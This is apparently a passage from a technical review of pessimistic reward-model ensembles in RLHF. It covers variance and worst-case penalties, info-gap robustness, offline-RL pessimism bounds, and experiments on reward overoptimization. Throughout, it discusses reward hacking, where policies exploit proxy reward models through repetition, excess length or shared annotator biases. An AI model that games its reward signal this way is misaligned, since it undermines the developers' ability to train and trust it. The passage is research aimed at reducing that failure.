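R = m − s²/t + s²/(2t) = m − s²/(2t)

This is the variance-penalized objective with λ = 1/(2t), or 1/(2β) in their notation. The normal distribution has no lower bound, so the deduction can grow without limit. By contrast, an adversary that can only reweight five scores can't push the result below the lowest score.

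Hansen and Sargent point out that the formula ranks options exactly as expected utility does with the utility function −e^(−r/t). A developer who distrusts the posterior and one who trusts it but fears low rewards can therefore make identical choices.

The second interpretation helps check whether a value of t is reasonable. Under that utility function, losing one point matters e^(1/t) times as much as gaining one. With t = 1 the ratio is 2.7, but with t = 0.01 it is about 10⁴³. Few people would defend so large a ratio as a view about good and bad answers, so a developer who uses such a small t needs to justify it by distrust of the posterior.

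Many of the objectives differ only in what the adversary may do with the members' weights:

| What the adversary may do | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the weights stay equal | Mean |
| Choose any weights | Minimum |
| Choose any weights up to one half, with five members | Average of the two lowest scores |
| Choose any weights, at t times the KL divergence | −t log E[e^(−r/t)] |
| Choose weights within a fixed squared distance of equality, including negative ones | m − ks |
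| Choose weights at a cost that grows with the squared distance, including negative ones | m − s²/(2t) |

Hansen and Sargent include a quadratic cost among their examples but require weights to be zero or positive. The usual formulas for the two spread penalties omit that requirement.

### When a penalty overrules every member

To see a practical consequence of negative weights, suppose five members score responses on a common zero and scale. They give one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and all give another response 1. Every member scores the first response higher. The first response's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4.

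| Rule | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 1 |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 |
| −t log E[e^(−r/t)], t = 1 | 2.22 | 1 |
| m − 0.5s² | −4 | 1 |
| m − s | 0 | 1 |

The second response scores higher under both spread penalties. The exact formula ranks the responses in the same order as the members do. The adversary moves almost all the weight off the fifth member, which incurs a penalty of 0.22, and the remaining members all assign a score of 2.

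This violates the monotonicity condition, under which an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Expected utility, maxmin expected utility and Hansen and Sargent's penalized adversary all satisfy it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats a choice as objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in a set, and as subjectively rational if its lowest expected value over the set is at least as high. Any choice that meets the first standard also meets the second.

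The weights show what goes wrong. The score m − ks equals a weighted sum of the members' scores, with weights

qᵢ = (1 − k(rᵢ − m)/s) / K

For the first response and k = 1, the four lower scores each get a weight of 0.3 and the fifth member's score of 12 gets −0.2, so a higher score from that member would lower the response's overall score. With the variance penalty, the fifth member's weight is −1.4. If the adversary with the quadratic cost could not use negative weights, the first response would score 2.125 and win.

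A small enough k prevents negative weights. In an ensemble of K members, no score can be more than √(K − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so every weight is zero or positive when k is at most 1/√(K − 1), which is 0.5 for five members and 0.33 for ten. No value of λ guarantees this for all scores, because a member's weight turns negative whenever its score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is one point at λ = 0.5.

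The spread penalties have a reasonable defense. If one member's score can be 10 points away from the others, the other four may also be unreliable, and the true reward could be below all five scores. Under a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 4, the first response has a 23% chance of being worth less than 1. The argument is coherent, but a normal distribution poorly describes four identical scores and one outlier.

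Hahami and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem with an example of ten members, in which eight scores are high and two are low. When β is small, the variance formula gives a value below all ten. They write that no distribution over the ensemble's scores can justify this, but they still recommend the formula for small ensembles, because a few scores give poor estimates of skew and other finer features of the distribution. With few members, the exact formula gives results that are too high on average compared with the full posterior, partly because five draws often miss the worst possibilities.

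When a penalized score falls below the lowest member's score, using that lowest score instead would fix the example but not the general problem. With λ = 0.5, member scores of 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3 give a penalized score of 1.68. Raising the last member's score to 10 gives −1.68, which the correction changes to 0, so a higher score from one member still lowers the response's penalized score from 1.68 to 0.

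### Requiring only a good enough reward

A lower confidence bound requires the developer to choose k, the number of standard deviations by which the estimate might be wrong. Sometimes a minimum acceptable reward is easier to specify. Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory starts from such a minimum and selects the option that can tolerate the largest error while still meeting it, a rule he calls robust satisficing.

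The theory uses a family of nested sets around a best estimate, with no assumption about which set is large enough. For one response, let the sets be the intervals from m − αs to m + αs for every α ≥ 0, and let r_c be the required reward. The worst reward in an interval is m − αs. It meets the requirement as long as α is no larger than

α̂ = (m − r_c) / s

A response's robustness is the highest k at which it still guarantees a required reward. Robust satisficing fixes the required reward and selects the most robust response, whereas the lower confidence bound approach fixes k and maximizes the guaranteed reward.

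The two rules can favor different responses. Suppose response D has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and response E has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With k = 1, D has the higher lower bound, at 1.0 compared with 0.9 for E. But if the requirement is 0.5, E has the higher robustness, at 2.33 compared with 1.5 for D. If the requirement is 1, D is more robust, and the two rules agree.

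Ben-Haim (2010) argues that when the options' curves cross like this, a person may prefer the more robust option even if they have a good idea of how large the error could be. If neither option can guarantee an acceptable result over that range of errors, it makes sense to choose the one that remains acceptable over more of it. He also gives conditions under which a more robust option is more likely to succeed. For example, if the true rewards of D and E were normally distributed around their means with the stated standard deviations, D would have a 93% chance of meeting the requirement of 0.5, and E would have a 99% chance.

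The rule does not reward exceeding the requirement for its own sake. With r_c = 0.5, a response with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a robustness of 10, while a response with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a robustness of only 4.5. The rule would therefore be a poor way to pick the best of many acceptable answers, but it could make sense for deciding whether an answer is safe to return. The requirement also needs a zero point, which a developer could set relative to a reference response, so that r_c = 0 means "at least as good as the reference."

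Sniedovich proves that info-gap robustness is a special case of maximin. In the maximin version, the decision maker chooses both an option and a value of α, and receives α if the requirement holds throughout the corresponding set and nothing otherwise. Ben-Haim agrees that one can always describe robust satisficing as maximin by assuming a suitable belief about the size of the error. But decision makers can't change their beliefs to make the worst case acceptable, so people with the same information can choose differently under the two rules. This practical difference is compatible with Sniedovich's proof. A developer choosing between the rules can usefully ask whether k or r_c is easier to justify.

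Sniedovich also objects that the analysis is local, because it starts from one estimate and works outward. According to the abstract of *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, the robustness measure is equivalent to an older concept, the radius of stability, which has the same limitation. Ben-Haim replies that the sets usually expand without limit, and that the method measures how wrong the estimate can be without assuming that it is right.

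The five-member example from the previous section shows why the reply is only partly convincing. Response C has a mean of 1.9, a standard deviation of 0.14 and a true reward of −0.5. The interval around its mean includes the true reward only when α reaches 17. With a requirement of 0.5, C has a robustness of 9.9 and the good response A has 7.9, so the rule picks C. The rule ranks responses by how far the reward can fall before it misses the requirement, measured in units of the members' disagreement, so letting the sets grow without limit doesn't help when that disagreement badly understates the error.

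### What the uncertainty set contains

The same objection applies to all robust rules, because they protect only against possibilities in the uncertainty set. An adversary that reweights the ensemble members can't introduce a reward function that none of them represents. C's lowest score is 1.7, so every weighting gives it at least 1.7, even though it is a bad response.

Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about how much weight each model deserves from doubt about the models themselves. Pessimistic optimization over a fixed ensemble addresses only the first. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* describes preferences that address both. The decision maker considers each explicitly stated model along with unspecified alternatives that are statistically close to it, with a penalty for distance. If the ensemble members might all be wrong, the developer can similarly enlarge the set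 until it includes that possibility.

But enlarging the set to allow for shared error doesn't necessarily change the choice or protect against that error. Suppose the true reward for each response may be up to 2 points below any member's score. The worst case is then the lowest score minus 2. Every response loses the same amount, so best-of-n picks the same response, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty stays the same.

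To change the ranking, the extra allowance must be larger for some responses than for others. It could grow with the distance from the preference data, as in the coverage-based estimate of Zhang, Ton and colleagues. Setting the allowance this way requires information about where the members are likely to fail together, which their disagreement doesn't provide. A guarantee also needs an error estimate that holds for each response and includes the errors the members share. If the developer has no such information and assumes that any response could have the lowest possible reward, every response has the same worst case. The best policy under a KL penalty is then π₀, the policy the developer started with.

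## What does pessimism guarantee when the error estimates are valid?

If a developer has an error estimate that holds for every response and includes the errors all ensemble members share, pessimism gives a guarantee about the true reward that can be proved in three lines.

### The basic bound

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the true reward of response y, r̂(y) its estimated reward and b(y) a valid error bound:

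|r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ b(y) for every response y

The pessimistic rule picks the response ŷ with the highest r̂(y) − b(y). For any other response y′, such as the best one available,

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − b(ŷ)

r̂(ŷ) − b(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y′) − b(y′)

r̂(y′) − b(y′) ≥ r(y′) − 2b(y′)

The first line holds because the estimate for ŷ is at most b(ŷ) too high, the second because ŷ has the highest penalized score, and the third because the estimate for y′ is at most b(y′) too low. Together they show that ŷ is at most 2b(y′) worse than y′.

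Plain maximization picks the response with the highest r̂(y). If that response is z, the same reasoning gives

r(z) ≥ r(y′) − b(y′) − b(z)

The possible loss now includes the error bound of the winning response. That bound may be the largest of all, because a large error is one way to get a high score. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Response | True reward | Estimate | b | Estimate − b |
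|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| C | −1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| D | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Plain maximization picks C, which is 4.0 worse than the best response, D, and within its loss bound of 5.5. Pessimism picks A, which is 1.0 worse than D and within its loss bound of 3.0.

Without C, plain maximization would pick D, while pessimism would still pick A, so pessimism isn't better in every case. It guarantees a response nearly as good as any whose reward the developer can estimate well, but it may pass over a better response whose reward is uncertain.

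The proof also works for whole policies. If π̂ maximizes the average of r̂ − b minus a KL penalty, then its average true reward minus that penalty is at most 2E[b(y)] below any other policy's, where E[b(y)] is the average of b over the other policy's responses. This assumes that training finds the maximum, which PPO may not do.

The bound has to hold for all candidates at once. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 candidates whose errors are independent and normal, and sets b at 1.96 standard deviations, the usual 95% interval. About 25 will be overrated by more than b, and selection favors those. For a 95% chance that every candidate is within its bound, b must be about 4.05 standard deviations.

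### A floor under the true reward

The first line of the proof needs only a lower bound on the true reward. The worst-case objective supplies one if, for each response, at least one member doesn't overestimate. That member's score is at most r(y), and the lowest score W(y) is no higher than that member's score, so

W(y) ≤ r(y) for every response y

Let r(y) be the true reward of response y, and W(y) the lowest score any ensemble member gives it. W(y) is a valid lower bound on r(y) if at least one member does not overrate y, and this can be a different member for each response. The response with the highest W(y) is then at most r(y′) − W(y′) worse than any other response y′, so the guarantee is weak if W(y′) is far below the true reward. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore ask for a penalized score that stays below the true reward and is close to it for good responses.

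The policy-level worst case is a floor only if at least one member doesn't overrate the policy as a whole. A valid response-level floor doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one member scores two responses 2 and 0, another scores them 0 and 2, and both responses are really worth 0. The response-level floor holds because one member is right about each response. But for a policy that picks each response half the time, both members give an average of 1, which is above the true average of 0.

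Coste and colleagues make a stronger claim for the worst-case objective. They write that taking the lowest score helps ensure that, as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, optimization "will not result in overoptimization". This doesn't follow. Suppose training moves a policy from response P to response Q:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest score | True reward |
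|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Member 1 never overestimates. The proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 5 to 2, which is overoptimization.

The floor does limit the damage, because optimization raises W, so the final true reward can't be lower than W's starting value. In the example, it can't fall below 0, and once the proxy reward is 1, it can't fall below 1. If the lowest score had started only 0.2 below the true reward, the true reward could never fall by more than 0.2 from its starting value. Coste and colleagues' statement is therefore nearly right when the floor is tight, but their condition doesn't require it to be tight.

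### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

The bound comes from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose actions using a fixed record of past ones. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a bandit, a set of actions with unknown average rewards, to explain the problem. If the data contain N trials of an action and each trial has noise with variance 1, the average of those trials has variance 1/N. A bad action that was tried only once can therefore look like the best one by luck.

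Suppose one action has a true average of 0.5 and 400 trials, and a hundred others have a true average of 0 and one trial each. The highest estimate among the hundred will be about 2.5, so plain maximization will almost certainly choose a bad action. A pessimistic rule instead subtracts four standard errors from each estimate, which is 0.2 for the good action and 4 for the others, and chooses the action with the highest result. With a probability of about 99.4%, every true average is within four standard errors of its estimate. In that case, the rule loses at most 0.4 compared with the good action. Any other action would lose 0.5, so the rule must choose the good one.

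Jin and colleagues call b an uncertainty quantifier if, with a stated probability, it bounds the error for every state and action at once. For a sequence of decisions, they prove that with such a b, the pessimistic policy's expected reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most twice the sum of b over the steps, averaged over the states and actions the optimal policy would encounter. Treating a response to a prompt as a single action gives the bound above. They also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

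The pessimistic penalty is the exploration bonus from online learning with its sign reversed. An online learner gets a bonus for uncertain actions because it can try them and find out whether they are good. A learner with a fixed dataset can't test an action before committing to it, so it penalizes uncertainty instead.

The guarantee is useful only if b is small for the actions a good policy takes, a condition researchers call coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the data must represent what every candidate policy might do, from single-policy coverage, where the data must represent only the policy used for comparison. Plain maximization generally needs all-policy coverage because it might choose any candidate, while pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. In the bandit example, the bound of 0.4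 would be the same whether the hundred bad actions had one trial each or a thousand.

A common measure of coverage for a comparison policy π′ is

C = E[π′(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], averaged over responses from π′

This version assumes that the starting policy π₀ also produced the data. If π′ always gives one response that π₀ gives 2% of the time, C is 50. C is also 50 if π₀ gives a correct answer 2% of the time, in many wordings, and π′ always gives that answer, using those wordings in the same proportions.

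### Pessimism with preference data

Preference data contain choices between responses instead of rewards, so the error bound has to come from the comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive one for a true reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. They fit the weights θ̂ with the Bradley-Terry model, construct a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability, and choose the policy with the best worst case over that set. If g is the difference between the policy's average features and a reference vector, the policy's value is

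θ̂ᵀg − f · √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

The matrix Σ summarizes how the compared responses differed in their features, and f shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for n comparisons. Coverage now means that a good policy differs from the reference in ways the comparisons tested.

Measuring reward relative to a reference removes the part of the reward that comparisons can't determine. For example, comparing two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) gives no information about the first weight, but that weight cancels when one response serves as the reference for the other.

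Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which simply maximizing the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every sample size n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n. They also prove that, given good coverage, no method can beat the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The theorem is much more useful for describing how the error shrinks than for calculating a penalty to subtract. With 512 features, 46,000 comparisons and true rewards between −3 and 3, the penalty for one response that differs from the reference in typical ways is about 53 times an unspecified constant, while no two rewards can differ by more than 6. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network that learns its own features.

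An ensemble can provide a valid bound if its developers build it for that purpose. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into L separate parts and train one member on each. Each member is a policy trained directly on preferences, and the reward it implies for a response depends on how much more likely it makes that response than the starting policy does. The developers don't need to know which policy produced the data. The training objective makes each member more cautious, as if the preferred response had lost two further comparisons. The method then takes the lowest reward implied by any member.

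For a finite number of prompts X and possible responses A per prompt, Barla and colleagues prove that this gives a valid lower bound on a response's average advantage over the responses in the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

L ≥ 3.5 · log(XA²/δ)

If each member independently has at least a one-in-four chance of not overestimating a response's reward, the probability that all L members overestimate it is at most (3/4)^L, which gives nearly the same constant. With five members, this bound is 24% for a single response. With 100 prompts, ten possible responses to each, and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 43 members.

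In the experiments with language models, two or three ensemble members were enough to stop performance from declining during training. For two of the models, adding more members made results worse because each member had less data. These results are encouraging but don't test the theorem, which requires many more members and treats every prompt and response separately. Extending the proof to general policies without knowing how the data were produced remains an open problem.

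Both papers define the true reward as whatever produced the annotators' choices. If annotators favor long answers for no good reason, that preference is part of the true reward, so a valid bound doesn't protect against it.

### Pessimism at inference time

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a single reward model and assumes only that the model's average squared error over responses from π₀ is ε². This is a weaker assumption than a bound on the error for every response.

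A bound on this average still limits the error for each response. A response with probability π₀(y) contributes π₀(y) times its squared error to the average, so its error is at most ε/√π₀(y). If ε is 0.1, the reward estimate for a response that π₀ gives 1% of the time could be off by a full point. If we use this error bound as b(y), the basic result limits the loss against a single response y′ to 2ε/√π₀(y′), or 2ε√C.

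But a correct answer can have thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability and therefore a huge b(y). Bounding the error of the whole policy avoids this problem. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's average error is at most ε√C, where C now measures how well π₀ covers that policy. Huang and colleagues prove that every method loses at least a quarter of ε√C on some problem.

Best-of-n can make any response at most n times as likely as it was under π₀, so its C is at most n and its average error at most ε√n. Up to constants, Huang and colleagues bound its loss by

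R · C · log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

where C describes the comparison policy and rewards lie between 0 and R. More samples make a good response more likely to be among the candidates, which shrinks the first term, but they also increase the second. At the best n, the loss is of order ε^(2/3), and the researchers show that best-of-n can't do better in general. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01. Best-of-n does nearly match the optimal rate under a stricter kind of coverage, in which the comparison policy makes no single response much more likely than π₀ does.

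Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes C directly:

maximize over π: E[r̂(x, y)] − β(C − 1)/2

The penalty is the χ² divergence from π₀. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws n responses, estimates λ from their scores, then accepts each one with probability proportional to its multiplier. It returns the first response accepted.

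With the χ² penalty, the multiplier grows linearly with the score, while with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Suppose π₀ gives one response with probability 0.001, the reward model scores it 1, and every other response gets 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives that response 96% of the time, compared with 1.1% under the χ² penalty. The response's high score may well be an error, since being wrong by a full point would add only 0.001 to the average squared error. Citing earlier work, Huang and colleagues note that sometimes no choice of β lets the KL version achieve the optimal guarantee.

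With β near ε/√C, InferenceTimePessimism has a loss of order ε√C, which matches the lower bound. Once the number of samples n is large enough, drawing more doesn't weaken the guarantee, though performance can still decline if it started above the guaranteed level. The best β depends on ε and C, which the developer usually doesn't know.

The experiments gave mixed results. On school math problems, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while InferenceTimePessimism with the best β raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences were small because answers were either right or wrong, which makes the two kinds of coverage coincide for the best policy.

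### Ensemble spread and the distance to the truth

To use an ensemble's standard deviation s in these proofs, a developer needs |m − r| ≤ ks for every candidate, where m is the mean score, r is the true reward and k is a constant. The usual ensemble, whose members differ only in their seeds, doesn't ensure this. Its s measures how much a score depends on the seed, but the error m − r also depends on the labels, the responses that annotators saw and the pretrained model, which all members share.

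In the linear model of Zhu and colleagues, when the comparisons determine a unique best fit, every seed leads to the same weights if training runs to completion. Five members would agree exactly, so s would be zero for every response. The fitted reward would still be wrong, because the comparisons are noisy and limited in number, and the valid bound would still be positive. Neural networks trained with different seeds do produce different scores, but the size of those differences has no guaranteed relation to the size of the error.

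Hahami and colleagues likewise write that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty. They note that in the training data, a pair that annotators would split 51 to 49 can get the same label as one they would split 99 to 1, which makes it harder for a reward model to learn how confident to be. They suggest training on graded preferences.

A penalty can improve accuracy even if it is not a valid bound on the reward model's error. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward. This penalty is not guaranteed to exceed the reward model's error, and their proof covers only a simplified linear setting. On the school math problems, the penalty raised best-of-512 accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On a harder set of reasoning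 tasks, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the response with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1%.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ensemble spread works as well. The proof requires the bound to hold for the responses that optimization selects, so checking how often the true reward lies within m ± ks on ordinary responses would not be enough.

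## What did the first experiments with simulated preferences show?

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of pessimistic reward ensembles on language models. They rebuilt the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with public models and data, and in some runs they also deliberately corrupted the preference labels.

### The setup

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions, and had it write two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions. The gold model, AlpacaFarm's own 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences, marked the better response in each pair. The researchers kept one copy of the dataset with these labels and made another with 25% of them reversed to imitate disagreement among annotators.

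The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds. The reward models scored the preferred response higher in 60 to 75% of held-out comparisons.

Best-of-n went up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, about 8.4 nats, which took roughly 700 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors. Drawing new responses for every n would have cost far more, so the researchers drew one large batch and calculated the expected result for each smaller n. For example, four responses form six possible pairs. The response with the highest proxy reward wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one. If their gold scores are g₁, g₂ and g₃, best-of-2 has an expected gold score of

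(3g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃) / 6

This estimate is unbiased, but it averages over fewer combinations as n approaches the size of the batch. If n equals the batch size, only one response per prompt counts.

PPO ran for 3,000 steps. The baseline was the average of five runs, each optimizing against a single reward model from the ensemble. The main PPO comparison used three training seeds, and most other comparisons used one seed.

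### Results for best-of-n

With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, the worst-case and variance-penalized objectives showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, but the mean objective overoptimized when the labels were noisy. All three ensemble objectives ended above the single-model baseline, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The paper's abstract gives the noisy-label figure as 70%.

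The clean-label result is weaker evidence against overoptimization than it may seem. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe at the sample sizes they could use, so they used noisy labels in some comparisons to make it visible. An ensemble has little overoptimization to prevent when optimizing against a single reward model barely produces any.

The percentages also need care, because a gold score has no natural zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but if the gold model added one point to every score, the same improvement would be a gain of 21%. Win rates avoid this problem. The researchers compared the final answers of each ensemble method with those of the single reward models, prompt by prompt, and counted how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's answer. With 25% label noise and λ = 0.5, the win rates were:

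| Proxy size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

In the setting with the 75% gain in gold score, the ensemble's win rate was about 58%, a modest majority of prompts. The benefit did not shrink with larger proxies, and in best-of-n it was greatest for the largest, which were nearly the size of the policy. The plain average came close to the variance penalty in best-of-n but did worse in PPO, with 50.8% for the smallest proxies and 56.2% for the largest.

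The individual reward models also differed in whether they overoptimized. In best-of-n, the one with the highest validation loss did not, while some with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, but a developer choosing one reward model by its validation loss would have had no useful warning of overoptimization.

### Results for PPO

In PPO without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized objectives reduced overoptimization and gave the best final gold scores, but the scores still declined during training. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop the decline, which lowered its final gold score considerably.

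For the main comparison, the researchers gave each method the KL penalty that produced its best final gold score. Developers without a gold model can't tune the penalty this way, but the two pessimistic objectives matched or beat the single-model average at every penalty tested, with the largest advantage at small penalties. The results also changed little over most reasonable values of λ.

Disagreement between members helps explain the difference from plain averaging. When PPO optimized the mean, the variance of the members' scores nearly tripled during training with clean labels. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. Under the variance penalty with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels. Some of that smaller growth is automatic, since the objective directly penalizes variance. The growth under the mean is more informative because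 that objective doesn't reward disagreement.

Increasing the ensemble from three members to four helped noticeably, while a fifth usually added little. The gains persisted with 35% label noise. The ensemble methods also remained stable in a run of 10,000 steps with a KL penalty of 0.01, and Coste and colleagues suggested that performance would stay close to optimal however far the optimization went. One setting is too little evidence for such a general claim, and because a KL penalty gives the objective a finite maximum, training may level off simply because it is near that maximum.

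In sample answers to a question about the closest airport to Seattle, pessimism reduced repetition without making the answers accurate. The policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport, then repeated several times that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty repeated themselves much less, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city, though it is about 14 miles south of downtown.

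### What the simulated design favors

Random label reversals are an unusually easy kind of error for an ensemble to handle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would choose the worse response 45% of the time when the true scores differ by 0.2, but 5% of the time when they differ by 3. The experiment reversed 25% of labels regardless of the gap, which added many gross mistakes with no pattern that a reward model could learn. A model can fit such a label only by memorizing the example, and what it memorizes may depend on its random seed.

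The variance measurements support this explanation. All five members trained on the same reversed labels, yet they disagreed far more at the start of PPO than members trained on clean labels. Each member had fit the noise differently, so their errors differed in ways an ensemble can detect. If annotators instead shared a habit, such as favoring long answers, every member would learn the same mistake.

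Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula that makes the dependence on the type of error explicit. If training reaches the exact optimum for a proxy reward r under a KL penalty of strength β, the gain in true reward r* on a prompt is

Cov(r*, e^(r/β) / E[e^(r/β)])

The covariance and the expectation are both taken over responses from the starting policy. If the members' errors are unbiased, they cancel as the ensemble grows, so the combined score approaches the true reward. The gain from optimizing the combined score likewise approaches the gain from optimizing the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show that reward hacking persists when the members share errors.

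Suppose the starting policy gives two responses equally often, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Optimizing the true reward raises the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.73. If every ensemble member scores the worse response 2 instead of 0, optimization lowers the average true reward to 0.27, no matter how many members there are. Random label noise puts the experiment closer to the first case.

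Using a gold model favors the method in another way, because the gold model is itself a learned model with flaws. If it scores a confident tone too highly, the proxies learn the same preference from its labels. A policy that exploits this preference then gets higher gold scores, which the experiment counts as an improvement. The test therefore measures how well an ensemble recovers the gold model's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

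With clean labels, the gains were smaller but still reached about 30%, and the PPO experiments also showed an advantage, so the results are not an artifact of label noise. Even with clean labels, however, the proxies learned from a judge that applied one fixed scoring function to every pair.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory of one. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the general lower-confidence-bound objective, compared three ways to build an ensemble of three members on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama:

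- Three separate reward models, each with its own full network.
- One shared network with three final layers, each of which turns the network's internal features into a score.
- One shared network with three final layers and three LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen network.

A LoRA adapter represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. With so few numbers to train, each ensemble member can adjust the internal features as well as the final layer. Adapters alone did not work well, because the pretrained network had not been trained to predict rewards. The researchers therefore trained the shared network on one preference dataset first, then trained the adapters and final layers on another.

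They had no gold model, so they used GPT-4 to compare the policy's answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline. Their training data included both human and simulated preferences. Ensembles consistently had higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n, the LoRA ensemble matched three separate models. In PPO, where three separate models did not fit in memory, the LoRA ensemble did best.

The lower confidence bound, m − ks, performed about as well as the plain mean in best-of-n, with no significant difference at k = 0.1 or 0.5. Both penalties were small. With three members, the mean gives the lowest score a weight of one third, and the penalty raises that weight to at most 38% at k = 0.1 and 57% at k = 0.5, if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by three rather than two. The optimization was also much weaker than in the 2023 experiments, since the largest n was 200, or about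 4.3 nats. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a larger penalty would perform under heavier optimization.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested the shared-network design with a stronger form of pessimism, the minimum of three scores. The policy and proxies were 1.3-billion-parameter OPT models, the gold model had 6.7 billion parameters, and PPO made 15 passes over the training prompts. Over three seeds, the gold reward rose and then fell with a single reward model. The shared network prevented much of this decline and reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models. It also needed only one pass over the preference data, compared with the three passes used for each separate model.

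The similar results are a little surprising, since final layers on a shared network can't correct features that the network computes wrongly. The separate models may have had much the same weakness because they all started from the same fine-tuned language model, but the experiment did not measure how correlated their errors were. Ahmed and colleagues chose three members, saying that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth. A larger ensemble of separate models might have outperformed the shared network.

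### Larger models

Later experiments mostly report training curves and win rates, so they don't directly test the 75% figure. They do test the stronger claim that pessimism practically eliminates overoptimization, but their results support that claim less well than the finding that pessimism reduces overoptimization.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, repeated the design with a 7-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Their ensembles had four members that differed only in their seeds. They report that most of the existing methods they tried, including the ensembles, still overoptimized. Responses grew almost to the maximum length under the variance penalty, as they did with a single reward model, but stayed shorter under the minimum.

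This conflicts less with the 2023 findings than it seems to. Dai and colleagues treat the KL penalty as a separate method and don't mention one in their description of the ensembles. Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimization in PPO without a KL penalty. In addition, Dai and colleagues were comparing the ensembles with their own method, which they may have tuned more carefully.

That method gives a very low value to any token, or piece of text, that the reward model's training data make very unlikely at that point in a response. A related measurement suggests why ensembles had trouble. In three PPO runs, the researchers paired new responses with the starting policy's responses and checked whether the proxy and the gold model ranked each pair the same way. The rankings matched 72 to 76% of the time when the new response contained only tokens that the training data supported, and 58 to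 62% of the time otherwise. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued. Ensemble members trained on the same data all have to extrapolate on such responses, and they may do so in similar ways.

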